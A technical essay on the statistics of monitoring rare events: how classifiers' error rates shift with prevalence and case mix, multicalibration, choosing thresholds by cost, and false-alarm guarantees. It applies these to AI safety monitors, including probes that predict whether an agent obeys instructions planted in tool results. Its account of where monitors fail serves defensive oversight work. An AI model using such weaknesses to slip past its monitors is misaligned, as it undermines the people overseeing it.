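Medical researchers have checked whether error rates change with prevalence by comparing studies of the same test in places where the disease was more or less common. Across 416 studies of 23 tests, sensitivity or specificity differed by up to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence at which a test had been studied. The association with prevalence was statistically significant for 8 of the 23 tests. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

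A later comparison of 6,909 studies found that recall and the false-alarm rate both tend to fall as a disease becomes rarer, just as they do when a judge's criterion becomes stricter. Compared with tests in the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, tests in the highest quarter had 1.47 times the odds of catching a sick person and 0.47 times the odds of clearing a healthy one. By these ratios, a test with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate where the disease is rarest would have 85% recall and a 19% false-alarm rate where it is most common.

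When a medical test's error rates differ between places with different prevalence, the cause is probably the mix of patients rather than prevalence itself. A specialist clinic sees more disease than a family doctor does, but it also sees sicker patients, and its patients without the disease often have symptoms that led another doctor to refer them. Researchers call the resulting differences in accuracy the spectrum effect.

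*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows how a test's error rates can change with prevalence even when the test stays the same. Doctors diagnose many diseases when a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, exceeds a fixed threshold. Prevalence falls when the average of the trait falls. In the paper's calculation, such a shift changed sensitivity and specificity by 30% and the likelihood ratios by a factor of ten.

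In a simple model, the trait follows a bell curve, and the test measures it with a random error half as large as the standard deviation between people. A person tests positive when the measurement is above the threshold that defines the disease.

| Prevalence | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 14.8% | 2.1 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 77% | 5.5% | 2.3 | 0.44 |
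| 1% | 71% | 1.2% | 2.8 | 0.85 |

When the disease is rare, most sick people are only just above the cutoff that defines it, so the test misses a larger share of them. Most healthy people are far below the cutoff, so the test rarely flags them. The calculated criterion rises by 0.85 even though the test hasn't changed, and an observer might conclude that the test had a prevalence effect. Judging one fixed set of cases at both prevalences avoids this mistake.

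In this example, the precision formula underestimates precision at 1% prevalence. With error rates measured at 50% prevalence, it predicts 5.5%, when the true figure is 38%. With the same error rates and a flag rate of 1.9%, the label-shift method estimates a prevalence of −18%, which is impossible. Monitors for things that vary by degree, such as how toxic or suspicious a message is, could have the same problem.

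The medical comparisons have other possible explanations too. Doctors who read scans usually know whether a disease is common among their patients, so the human prevalence effect may explain some of the difference. The diagnosis that researchers treat as the truth can also be wrong, which can make measured recall fall with prevalence even when true recall stays the same. Suppose that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that auditors recognise every positive but wrongly call 1% of negatives positive. If the monitor and the auditors make their errors independently, the measured recall is 89% at a prevalence of 50% but only 46% at 1%, because about half of the cases labelled positive are then really negative.

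### Estimating prevalence when the mix changes

Researchers often measure a classifier's error rates on a small sample and apply them to a much larger set. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from different reviews, which the model had to classify as similar or not. It then used these rates to correct the model's counts across 65,704 pairs. The paper's confidence intervals account for the sample's small size and for variation between the reviewed papers, but they assume that the error rates are the same in the full set. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation. Reusing a judge's error rates to evaluate a different AI model requires what *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls a "judge-invariance assumption".

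Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that such corrections fail under covariate shift. The mix of cases then changes, but cases with the same features are still equally likely to be positive. Suppose that a payment monitor does better on new accounts than on established ones:

| | New accounts | Established accounts |
|---|---|---|
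| Share that is fraudulent | 10% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of the labelled data | 50% | 50% |
| Share of this month's payments | 10% | 90% |

Prevalence falls from 5.5% in the labelled data to 1.9% this month. Overall recall falls from 86% to 71% and the overall false-alarm rate from 2.9% to 1.4%, though neither rate has changed within either group. The monitor flags 2.7% of this month's payments, which is less than the old false-alarm rate of 2.9%, so the usual formula gives a prevalence of −0.3%.

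Ordinary calibration does better but still overestimates the fraud rate. In the labelled data, 63% of flagged payments and 0.8% of unflagged ones are fraudulent. Applying these probabilities to this month's payments gives an estimated fraud rate of 2.5%, which is too high because a flag on an established account is weaker evidence of fraud than a flag on a new one.

The solution that Linder and colleagues propose is multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be right within each group as well as on average. It comes from research on fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it to protect subpopulations from predictions that are accurate only for the population as a whole. If f(X) is the probability for a case with features X, and Y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, the requirement is roughly

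$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y - f(X)\mid X \in \text{group},\ f(X) \in \text{band}\,] \approx 0$$

for every group on a chosen list and every band of probabilities. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same condition to language models that compare two answers, to remove known biases from their verdicts.

In the payment example, a multicalibrated monitor would give a flagged payment a probability of 67% if it came from a new account and 34% if it came from an established one. For unflagged payments, the figures would be 1.2% and 0.5%. These probabilities average 1.9% over this month's payments, which is the true prevalence.

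The proof relies on one identity. Let w(X) be the ratio of how common the features X are in the new data to how common they were in the labelled data. If the relation between features and labels hasn't changed, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,Y - f(X)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(X)\,(Y - f(X))\,].$$

The left side is the error in the estimated prevalence. In the example, w is 0.2 for new accounts and 1.8 for established ones, so the right side is a weighted sum of the average errors in the two groups. Multicalibration makes both averages close to zero, so the sum is close to zero whatever the weights, and the developer doesn't need to know the new mix in advance. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, had already connected multicalibration with valid estimates in new populations. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the guarantee carries over when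 w is close to the functions used to check the calibration, which here identify the two groups.

Linder and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation and on two real tasks. In the simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, but the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. The real tasks were estimating employment in different US states from census survey data and classifying political texts from four countries with a language model. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both tasks. However, employment is a very common category, so the employment result is weak evidence about rare events.

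The method can only correct for differences that the developer included. Linder and colleagues advise that the calibration data cover the main features on which new populations may differ. For example, if this month's buyers come from a different mix of countries than earlier buyers, but the developer checked only account age, the estimate can still be biased.

Calibration within groups also takes many labels when positives are rare. Unflagged payments from established accounts make up 89% of this month's total, and 0.5% of them are fraudulent. A developer who labels 2,000 of them finds ten frauds on average, with a standard deviation of about three. This variation alone adds an error of 0.14 percentage points to the estimated prevalence, which is tolerable when the prevalence is 1.9% but not when it is 0.1%.

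Finally, multicalibration doesn't help if the relation between features and labels changes, as when fraudsters start to imitate ordinary customers. *Available Guardrails* (2026), on classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough, points out that the features then contain no signal to base a correction on. Fresh labels can restore precision, but the system then answers fewer cases. With a shift of this kind at 5% severity, it answered only about half as many as before, and at 10% it answered none.

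The same limitation applies to label shift, in which rarer positives make every feature weaker evidence. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) presents a choice between assuming that the scores of each class stay stable and assuming that the calibration curve, which turns scores into probabilities, does. For the earlier monitor that gave only the probabilities 90%, 50% and 10%, the output on the new cases implies a prevalence of 10% if the scores of each class are stable, or 29.5% if the calibration curve is. When the two estimates are far apart, the developer has to find out which assumption is true before relying on either estimate.

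### Checks on the assumption

The easiest check is to break down both error rates by type of case before using the monitor. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate for each type of negative and recall for each type of attack. If the rates are similar across types, a change in the mix of cases will have little effect on the overall rates. If they range from 40% to 95%, as in the fraud example, the overall figure will no longer be accurate after the mix changes.

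Other checks use only unlabelled cases. Under label shift, the flag rate must lie between the false-alarm rate and recall. In the disease example, the flag rate is 1.9% and the old false-alarm rate was 14.8%, so the error rates must have changed. The payment example is less clear because its flag rate is only 0.2 percentage points below the old false-alarm rate. If the developer measured that false-alarm rate on 5,000 negatives, its standard error alone is 0.24 points.

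This test is stronger with several score bands. The monitor with three probabilities gave a probability of 50% to a fifth of the positives and a fifth of the negatives. Under label shift, a fifth of all new cases should get 50%, whatever the prevalence. If 26% of 1,000 new cases get that score, something other than prevalence has changed. None of these tests can detect new positives that score exactly like ordinary negatives.

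Auditors who check every flag can also keep the false-alarm rate up to date with almost no extra work. When positives are rare, nearly every case is a negative, so the rate is close to the number of false flags divided by the number of cases. Auditors can detect a possible change in recall from the mix of confirmed positives. In the fraud example, hard frauds make up 10% of the confirmed cases at the start and 81% when only 20 easy ones remain. A developer who sees such a shift should stop relying on the old recall.

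Measuring the new recall is much harder. Rerunning the old test set would still give 84%, because that set contains the old mix of frauds. Only audits of unflagged payments can show that the monitor now misses 120 frauds a month rather than 15. In the last month of the example, 5,000 random audits of these payments would find six frauds on average, compared with fewer than one if recall were still 84%.

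These audits can also replace the old error rates in the prevalence estimate. One method, PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, starts with the share of positives in a freshly labelled sample. It then adjusts this share according to how the flag rate in the sample differs from the flag rate in all the new cases:

$$\hat\pi = \text{share of positives in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{flag rate overall} - \text{flag rate in the sample}).$$

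The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the sample is random, the term in brackets is zero on average, so a bad monitor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, every new population needs its own labels.

A developer who can't afford fresh labels can still calculate how wrong the old rates would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for three comparisons between versions of a system. When it allowed for an error of five percentage points in each version's estimated prevalence, only one of the three differences was certain to keep its sign. For rare events, a far smaller error is enough to overturn a conclusion, as the earlier example with a prevalence of 0.22% showed.

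Checks during use may also be too slow to protect the cases that arrive in the meantime. *Available Guardrails* reports a detection rate of only 11.3% after 2,000 labelled probes in tests where the relation between features and labels changed by 2.5%.

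## Whether a threshold can be set for events that are hardly ever seen

Even if a monitor's error rates stay the same, someone has to choose the score above which it flags a case. The choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is often a guess for rare events. It also depends on error rates among the highest scores, where developers have few labelled cases.

### The price of a miss

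Suppose that a case has a probability p of being positive, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the case unflagged then costs p times the cost of a miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that the costs of any yes-or-no decision reduce to a single number in this way, even if correct decisions have costs or benefits of their own. The posterior odds on the left are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, so the evidence must satisfy

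$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The table applies this to a miss that is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The error rates hold for bell curves of equal width and a d′ of 3.

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio required | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 99% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 77% | 1.2% |
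| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 0.12% |

If the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays fixed, the best threshold rises as events become rarer, so a monitor that misses half the positives may be set correctly. If prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.001% and the developer keeps the old threshold, the monitor will catch about 4.5 more of the ten positives in a million cases than it would at the new best threshold, but raise 65,600 more false alarms. That is about 14,700 false alarms for each extra positive, when the developer considers a miss only as bad as 1,000 false alarms. People who require stronger evidence when targets are rare are therefore adjusting in the right direction, though not necessarily by the right amount.

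Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent credit card payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the probability is above about 2%.

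### When nobody knows the price

A bank knows the size of a payment, but nobody has a comparable figure for the cost of a weapon getting onto an aircraft. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, recommends estimating both the costs and the probabilities from past examples, but the rarest and worst events have no past examples with known costs.

The guess matters a great deal. At a prevalence of 0.001%, the same monitor should behave very differently depending on how bad a miss is:

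| A miss is as bad as | Recall | False alarms per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 21% | 72 |
| 1,000 | 49% | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 77% | 11,700 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 66,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 232,000 |

When positives are rare, the threshold depends almost entirely on the prevalence multiplied by the harm from a miss. Overestimating the prevalence tenfold therefore has the same effect as overestimating the harm tenfold, and estimates of very low prevalences can easily be wrong by that much. If the harm from a miss is unlimited, the rule is to flag everything, which doesn't help anyone with a limited number of reviewers.

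An organisation can instead start from the number of cases it can review and work out the relative weight of misses and false alarms that its threshold implies. Suppose that 10 of its 100,000 daily cases are positive and it reviews the 500 with the highest scores. With a d′ of 3, the last case reviewed has about a 1 in 400 chance of being positive. By stopping there, the organisation treats a miss as about 400 times as bad as a false alarm. Its managers may find it easier to judge whether a case with a 1 in 400 chance is worth reading than to judge how bad a disaster would be. If they think another such case is clearly worth reading, they need more reviewers.

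### Three policies as prevalence falls

Few developers recalculate a threshold from the relative harm of misses and false alarms whenever prevalence changes. They are more likely to keep the threshold fixed, flag a fixed share of cases, or adjust the threshold so that a fixed share of flags is correct. The table compares these three policies for a monitor with a d′ of 3 that reads a million cases a month. At a prevalence of 1%, all three use the same threshold, and half the flags are correct. The last column shows how many false alarms would have to be as harmful as one miss for the threshold to be the best one.

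| Policy | Prevalence | Cases flagged | False alarms | Recall | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1% | 14,200 | 7,100 | 71% | 5.7 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.1% | 7,900 | 7,200 | 71% | 58 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.01% | 7,200 | 7,200 | 71% | 580 |
| Fixed share | 0.1% | 14,200 | 13,400 | 78% | 120 |
| Fixed share | 0.01% | 14,200 | 14,100 | 79% | 1,200 |
| Fixed precision | 0.1% | 700 | 350 | 35% | 3.4 |
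| Fixed precision | 0.01% | 21 | 10 | 10% | 2.6 |

With a fixed threshold, recall and the number of false alarms hardly change as events become rarer. The workload halves as the true positives disappear, then stops falling because nearly all remaining flags are false. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to programs that remove low-risk patients from a radiologist's list. At very low prevalence, the share of patients removed is about one minus the false-alarm rate, so it barely depends on how many have cancer.

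Flagging a fixed share keeps the workload constant and raises recall slightly, because the items with the next-highest scores fill the places that true positives used to take. It also nearly doubles the number of false alarms.

Keeping precision fixed spares reviewers almost all the false alarms, but recall falls from 71% to 10%. A manager who raises the threshold until half the flags are correct again therefore causes a prevalence effect in a frozen classifier as large as any in people. If a miss is 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, recall should fall, but only to 16%. The other two policies err in the opposite direction, because they use reviewers' time as if a miss had become at least a hundred times worse. That may still be the right choice if the original threshold was too strict, as it would be wherever a miss is far worse than six false alarms.

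### How little data there is in the tail

All of these thresholds depend on the developer knowing the monitor's error rates at high scores. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 30,000 negatives, the rule of three used for audits gives an upper bound of about 0.01% on its false-alarm rate, with 95% confidence. If it catches 36 of 40 known positives, its measured recall is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 76% to 97%.

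At a prevalence of 0.01%, the monitor's precision could be anywhere from 43% to 100%, and at 0.001% it could be as low as 7%, even though the monitor sounds well tested. To be confident of 90% precision at 0.001%, the developer would need to test it on about 3.5 million negatives without a false alarm.

Fitting a smooth curve to the scores and extending it into the tail doesn't solve the problem, because the tail may contain a different kind of case. Suppose the scores of most negatives follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the threshold where the curve implies one false alarm in 10,000 negatives. If one negative in 1,000 is of an odd kind that scores above the threshold half the time, the true false-alarm rate is about six times as high. A sample of 1,000 negatives would contain only one of these odd cases on average.

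The standard method in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) has a related problem. It estimates the curve's slope from a window of nearby scores, and the window's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 cases, the window covers roughly one percentage point, which is too wide for rates of around 1% or less. The paper develops separate methods for the tail, but they need further assumptions about the tail's shape.

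When a sample contains no rare events, their absence can also be mistaken for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examined how a language model's behaviour changes as tool failures become rarer. In a first analysis, none of the 90 experimental cells at the three rarest rates contained a failure, because there were too few trials. The result looked just like the sharp collapse in behaviour that the study had predicted.

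### What artificial positives can add

A developer with only 40 real positives can generate 10,000 artificial ones. If the monitor catches 9,000 of them, the interval for recall narrows to between 89% and 91%, but only for positives like those the generator produces. If half the real positives are of a kind the generator never produces, and the monitor catches 20% of those and 90% of the rest, its true recall is 55%.

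Artificial positives are better at revealing failures. If the monitor misses most artificial positives of a kind that could really occur, the developer has found a weakness. The 40 real positives can show whether the artificial ones are too easy. If the monitor catches 99% of the artificial positives but only 36 of the 40 real ones, the two sets almost certainly differ, because a monitor with 99% recall on real positives would miss four or more out of 40 less than once in a thousand tries.

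Artificial positives can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate or the prevalence, however many there are. Training on them, as with SMOTE, can also distort the probabilities needed to set a threshold that balances the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms.

Discarding negatives from the training set so that a cut-off of 0.5 suits the costs of errors wastes data. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer using Elkan's rebalancing formula keeps only one negative in 1,000 and loses most of the evidence about what ordinary high-scoring negatives look like. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities.

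### Good averages and bad top scores

Those probabilities need to be accurate near the threshold, but the usual measures of calibration barely reflect errors there. Suppose that a monitor gives accurate, very low probabilities to 999,000 of a million cases. It gives the other 1,000 a probability of 90%, but only 30% of them are positive. Averaged over all cases, the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency is 0.06 percentage points, which looks excellent. But reviewers who expect 900 real positives among the top 1,000 cases will find 300.

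The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness, because few of the pairs it compares involve the highest-scoring negatives. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether activation probes could predict if an AI agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool result it had just read. One probe ranked individual attempts well, with an area of 0.92. But at a threshold designed to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed.

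In another test, Gao trained a probe specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. The area under its whole curve fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already inspected. A similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

*PSA*, a post about classifiers that detect misaligned AI, advises developers to report recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% instead. This is a clear improvement, though even 0.1% is high for very rare events.

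### Thresholds with a guarantee

Neyman–Pearson classification lets a developer choose a classifier without deciding how much weight to give a miss. The developer sets a limit α on one error rate, here the false-alarm rate, and looks for the classifier within that limit that misses the fewest events. The obvious method, picking the threshold at which the measured false-alarm rate just meets the limit, can leave the true rate above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%, and only about half the resulting classifiers had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

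Their own algorithm builds in a safety margin and works with any classifier that outputs a score:

1. Set aside n negatives that play no part in training.
2. Score them with the trained classifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate an upper limit on the chance that a threshold at the k-th score breaks the limit α:

$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

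4. Use the lowest rank for which v(k) is at most 5%, and flag every new case that scores above it.

The formula uses the same probabilities as counting heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The ideal threshold is the one that exactly a share α of all negatives exceed, so each of the n sampled negatives scores below it with probability 1 − α. The k-th lowest score can be below it only if at least k of the sampled negatives are. With 5,000 negatives and a limit of 1%, the algorithm chooses a threshold that 38 of them exceed, compared with 50 if the threshold were set so that 1% of the sample exceeded it.

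The guarantee requires that the set-aside negatives be independent of each other and of the training data, and that future negatives come from the same distribution. Prevalence can change, because the calculation uses only negatives. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two bell curves, one for negatives centred on 0 and one for positives centred on 2. When positives become twice as common as negatives, the threshold that minimizes total errors drops to 0.65, with a false-alarm rate of 25.7%. The Neyman–Pearson threshold stays at 1.65, with a rate of 5%. It would also stay there if positives became rare, so this method amounts to a fixed threshold.

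The algorithm also needs a minimum number of negatives. Below it, even a threshold at the highest score in the set doesn't give 95% confidence:

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A developer with only the minimum number of negatives must set the threshold no lower than the score of the highest-scoring negative. For a monitor with a d′ of 3 and a false positive limit of 0.01%, recall would typically be about 14%. Ten times as many negatives would raise it to about 21%, and perfect knowledge of the tail of the negatives' score distribution would raise it to only 24%. More data can make a threshold safe without improving the monitor's ability to distinguish positives from negatives with similar scores.

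The same algorithm can guarantee recall if the developer sets aside positives instead. Guaranteeing 90% recall requires at least 29 positives, and guaranteeing 99% requires at least 299. With 40 positives and a target of 90%, the developer has to set the threshold at the lowest score among the positives, however many negatives score higher.

Gao tests such guarantees on AI agents. One browser-based test had only 23 independent negatives, too few to certify a false-alarm rate of even 10%, so the procedure set no threshold. In the test with planted instructions, 100 negatives were enough to certify a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9%. But the probe then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new negatives, or 18.7%. If these had come from the same distribution as the first 100, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%, so the threshold probably failed because the cases had changed.

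Each of Gao's cases consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in ten checks 40% of the time. For any monitor that checks the same task repeatedly, a guaranteed false-alarm rate per check is therefore much weaker than the same guarantee per task.

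Conformal risk control, a newer method, gives a guarantee that holds on average. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that read a language model's answer as it appears and raise an alarm at the first step with too low a safety score. For a limit on false alarms, the threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{\text{false alarms on the set-aside negatives} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

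With 5,000 negatives and a limit of 1%, controlling only the average false-alarm rate allows 49 false alarms, instead of 38 under the high-probability guarantee. The true rate would then exceed 1% nearly half the time, although it would average no more than 1% over many repetitions. That average may be of little use to a developer who sets only one threshold. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) also describes the high-probability guarantee as more appropriate when one type of error is worse than the other.

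Schirmer and colleagues found that false-alarm rates stayed within the limits in tests on maths problems and harmful conversations. Recall depended on the safety score. It was close to 100% on a dataset for which the scoring model had been specifically trained, and below 80% on another scored by a general-purpose safety model. This method, too, assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases.

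Conformal risk control can also guarantee a limit on average loss instead of error rate, but only if the maximum possible loss is known, as *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains. If that maximum is B, the 1 in the numerator becomes B. Suppose the worst miss is as bad as a million false alarms. Guaranteeing an average loss of no more than one false alarm per case would then take at least 999,999 calibration cases, even if the monitor made no errors on them.

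When monitors pass cases from one stage to the next, the usual guarantees don't by themselves show how much each stage adds to the risk of the whole system, according to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026). Another extension, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), lets the classifier abstain and limits both kinds of error among the cases it decides. This leaves open how many cases a person must review when events are rare.

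### When acting on a flag does more harm than good

If a monitor intervenes automatically, a false alarm does more harm than wasting a reviewer's time. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured this harm in four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Theron replaced the stated confidence with 10% or 95%, after either a wrong step or a sound one, and let the model continue. The 10% figure helped models recover from errors, but it also led them to abandon correct reasoning.

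The break-even precision is the share of flags that must be correct for the gains to outweigh the harm:

$$\text{break-even precision} = \frac{\text{harm to sound cases}}{\text{gain on errors} + \text{harm to sound cases}}.$$

This is the cost-based rule with measured effects in place of assumed costs. It applies to the average flag, so the lowest-scoring flags may still do harm even when precision is above break-even. The gains and harms below are percentage-point changes in the share of correct final answers. They come from prompts that told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%. The last column is for prompts without that instruction.

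| Model | Gain after a wrong step | Harm after a sound step | Break-even precision | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% | 67.3% |

The 20.5% figure is the least certain, because it rests on only 25 problems and the measured harm was not statistically significant. All the figures come from small models and maths problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

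The range still matters for rare events because each break-even precision implies a minimum prevalence of errors. A monitor with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 would help Mistral only if at least 4.6% of the steps it checked were wrong. For Phi-4, 0.3% would be enough. If errors became rarer than these minimums, the same monitor would lower the share of correct answers, even though its recall and false-alarm rate had not changed.

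These minimums assume a single check at the right step, but a real monitor checks every step. Theron calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a model whose first error comes at the sixth step has only a 77% chance of reaching it without a false alarm.
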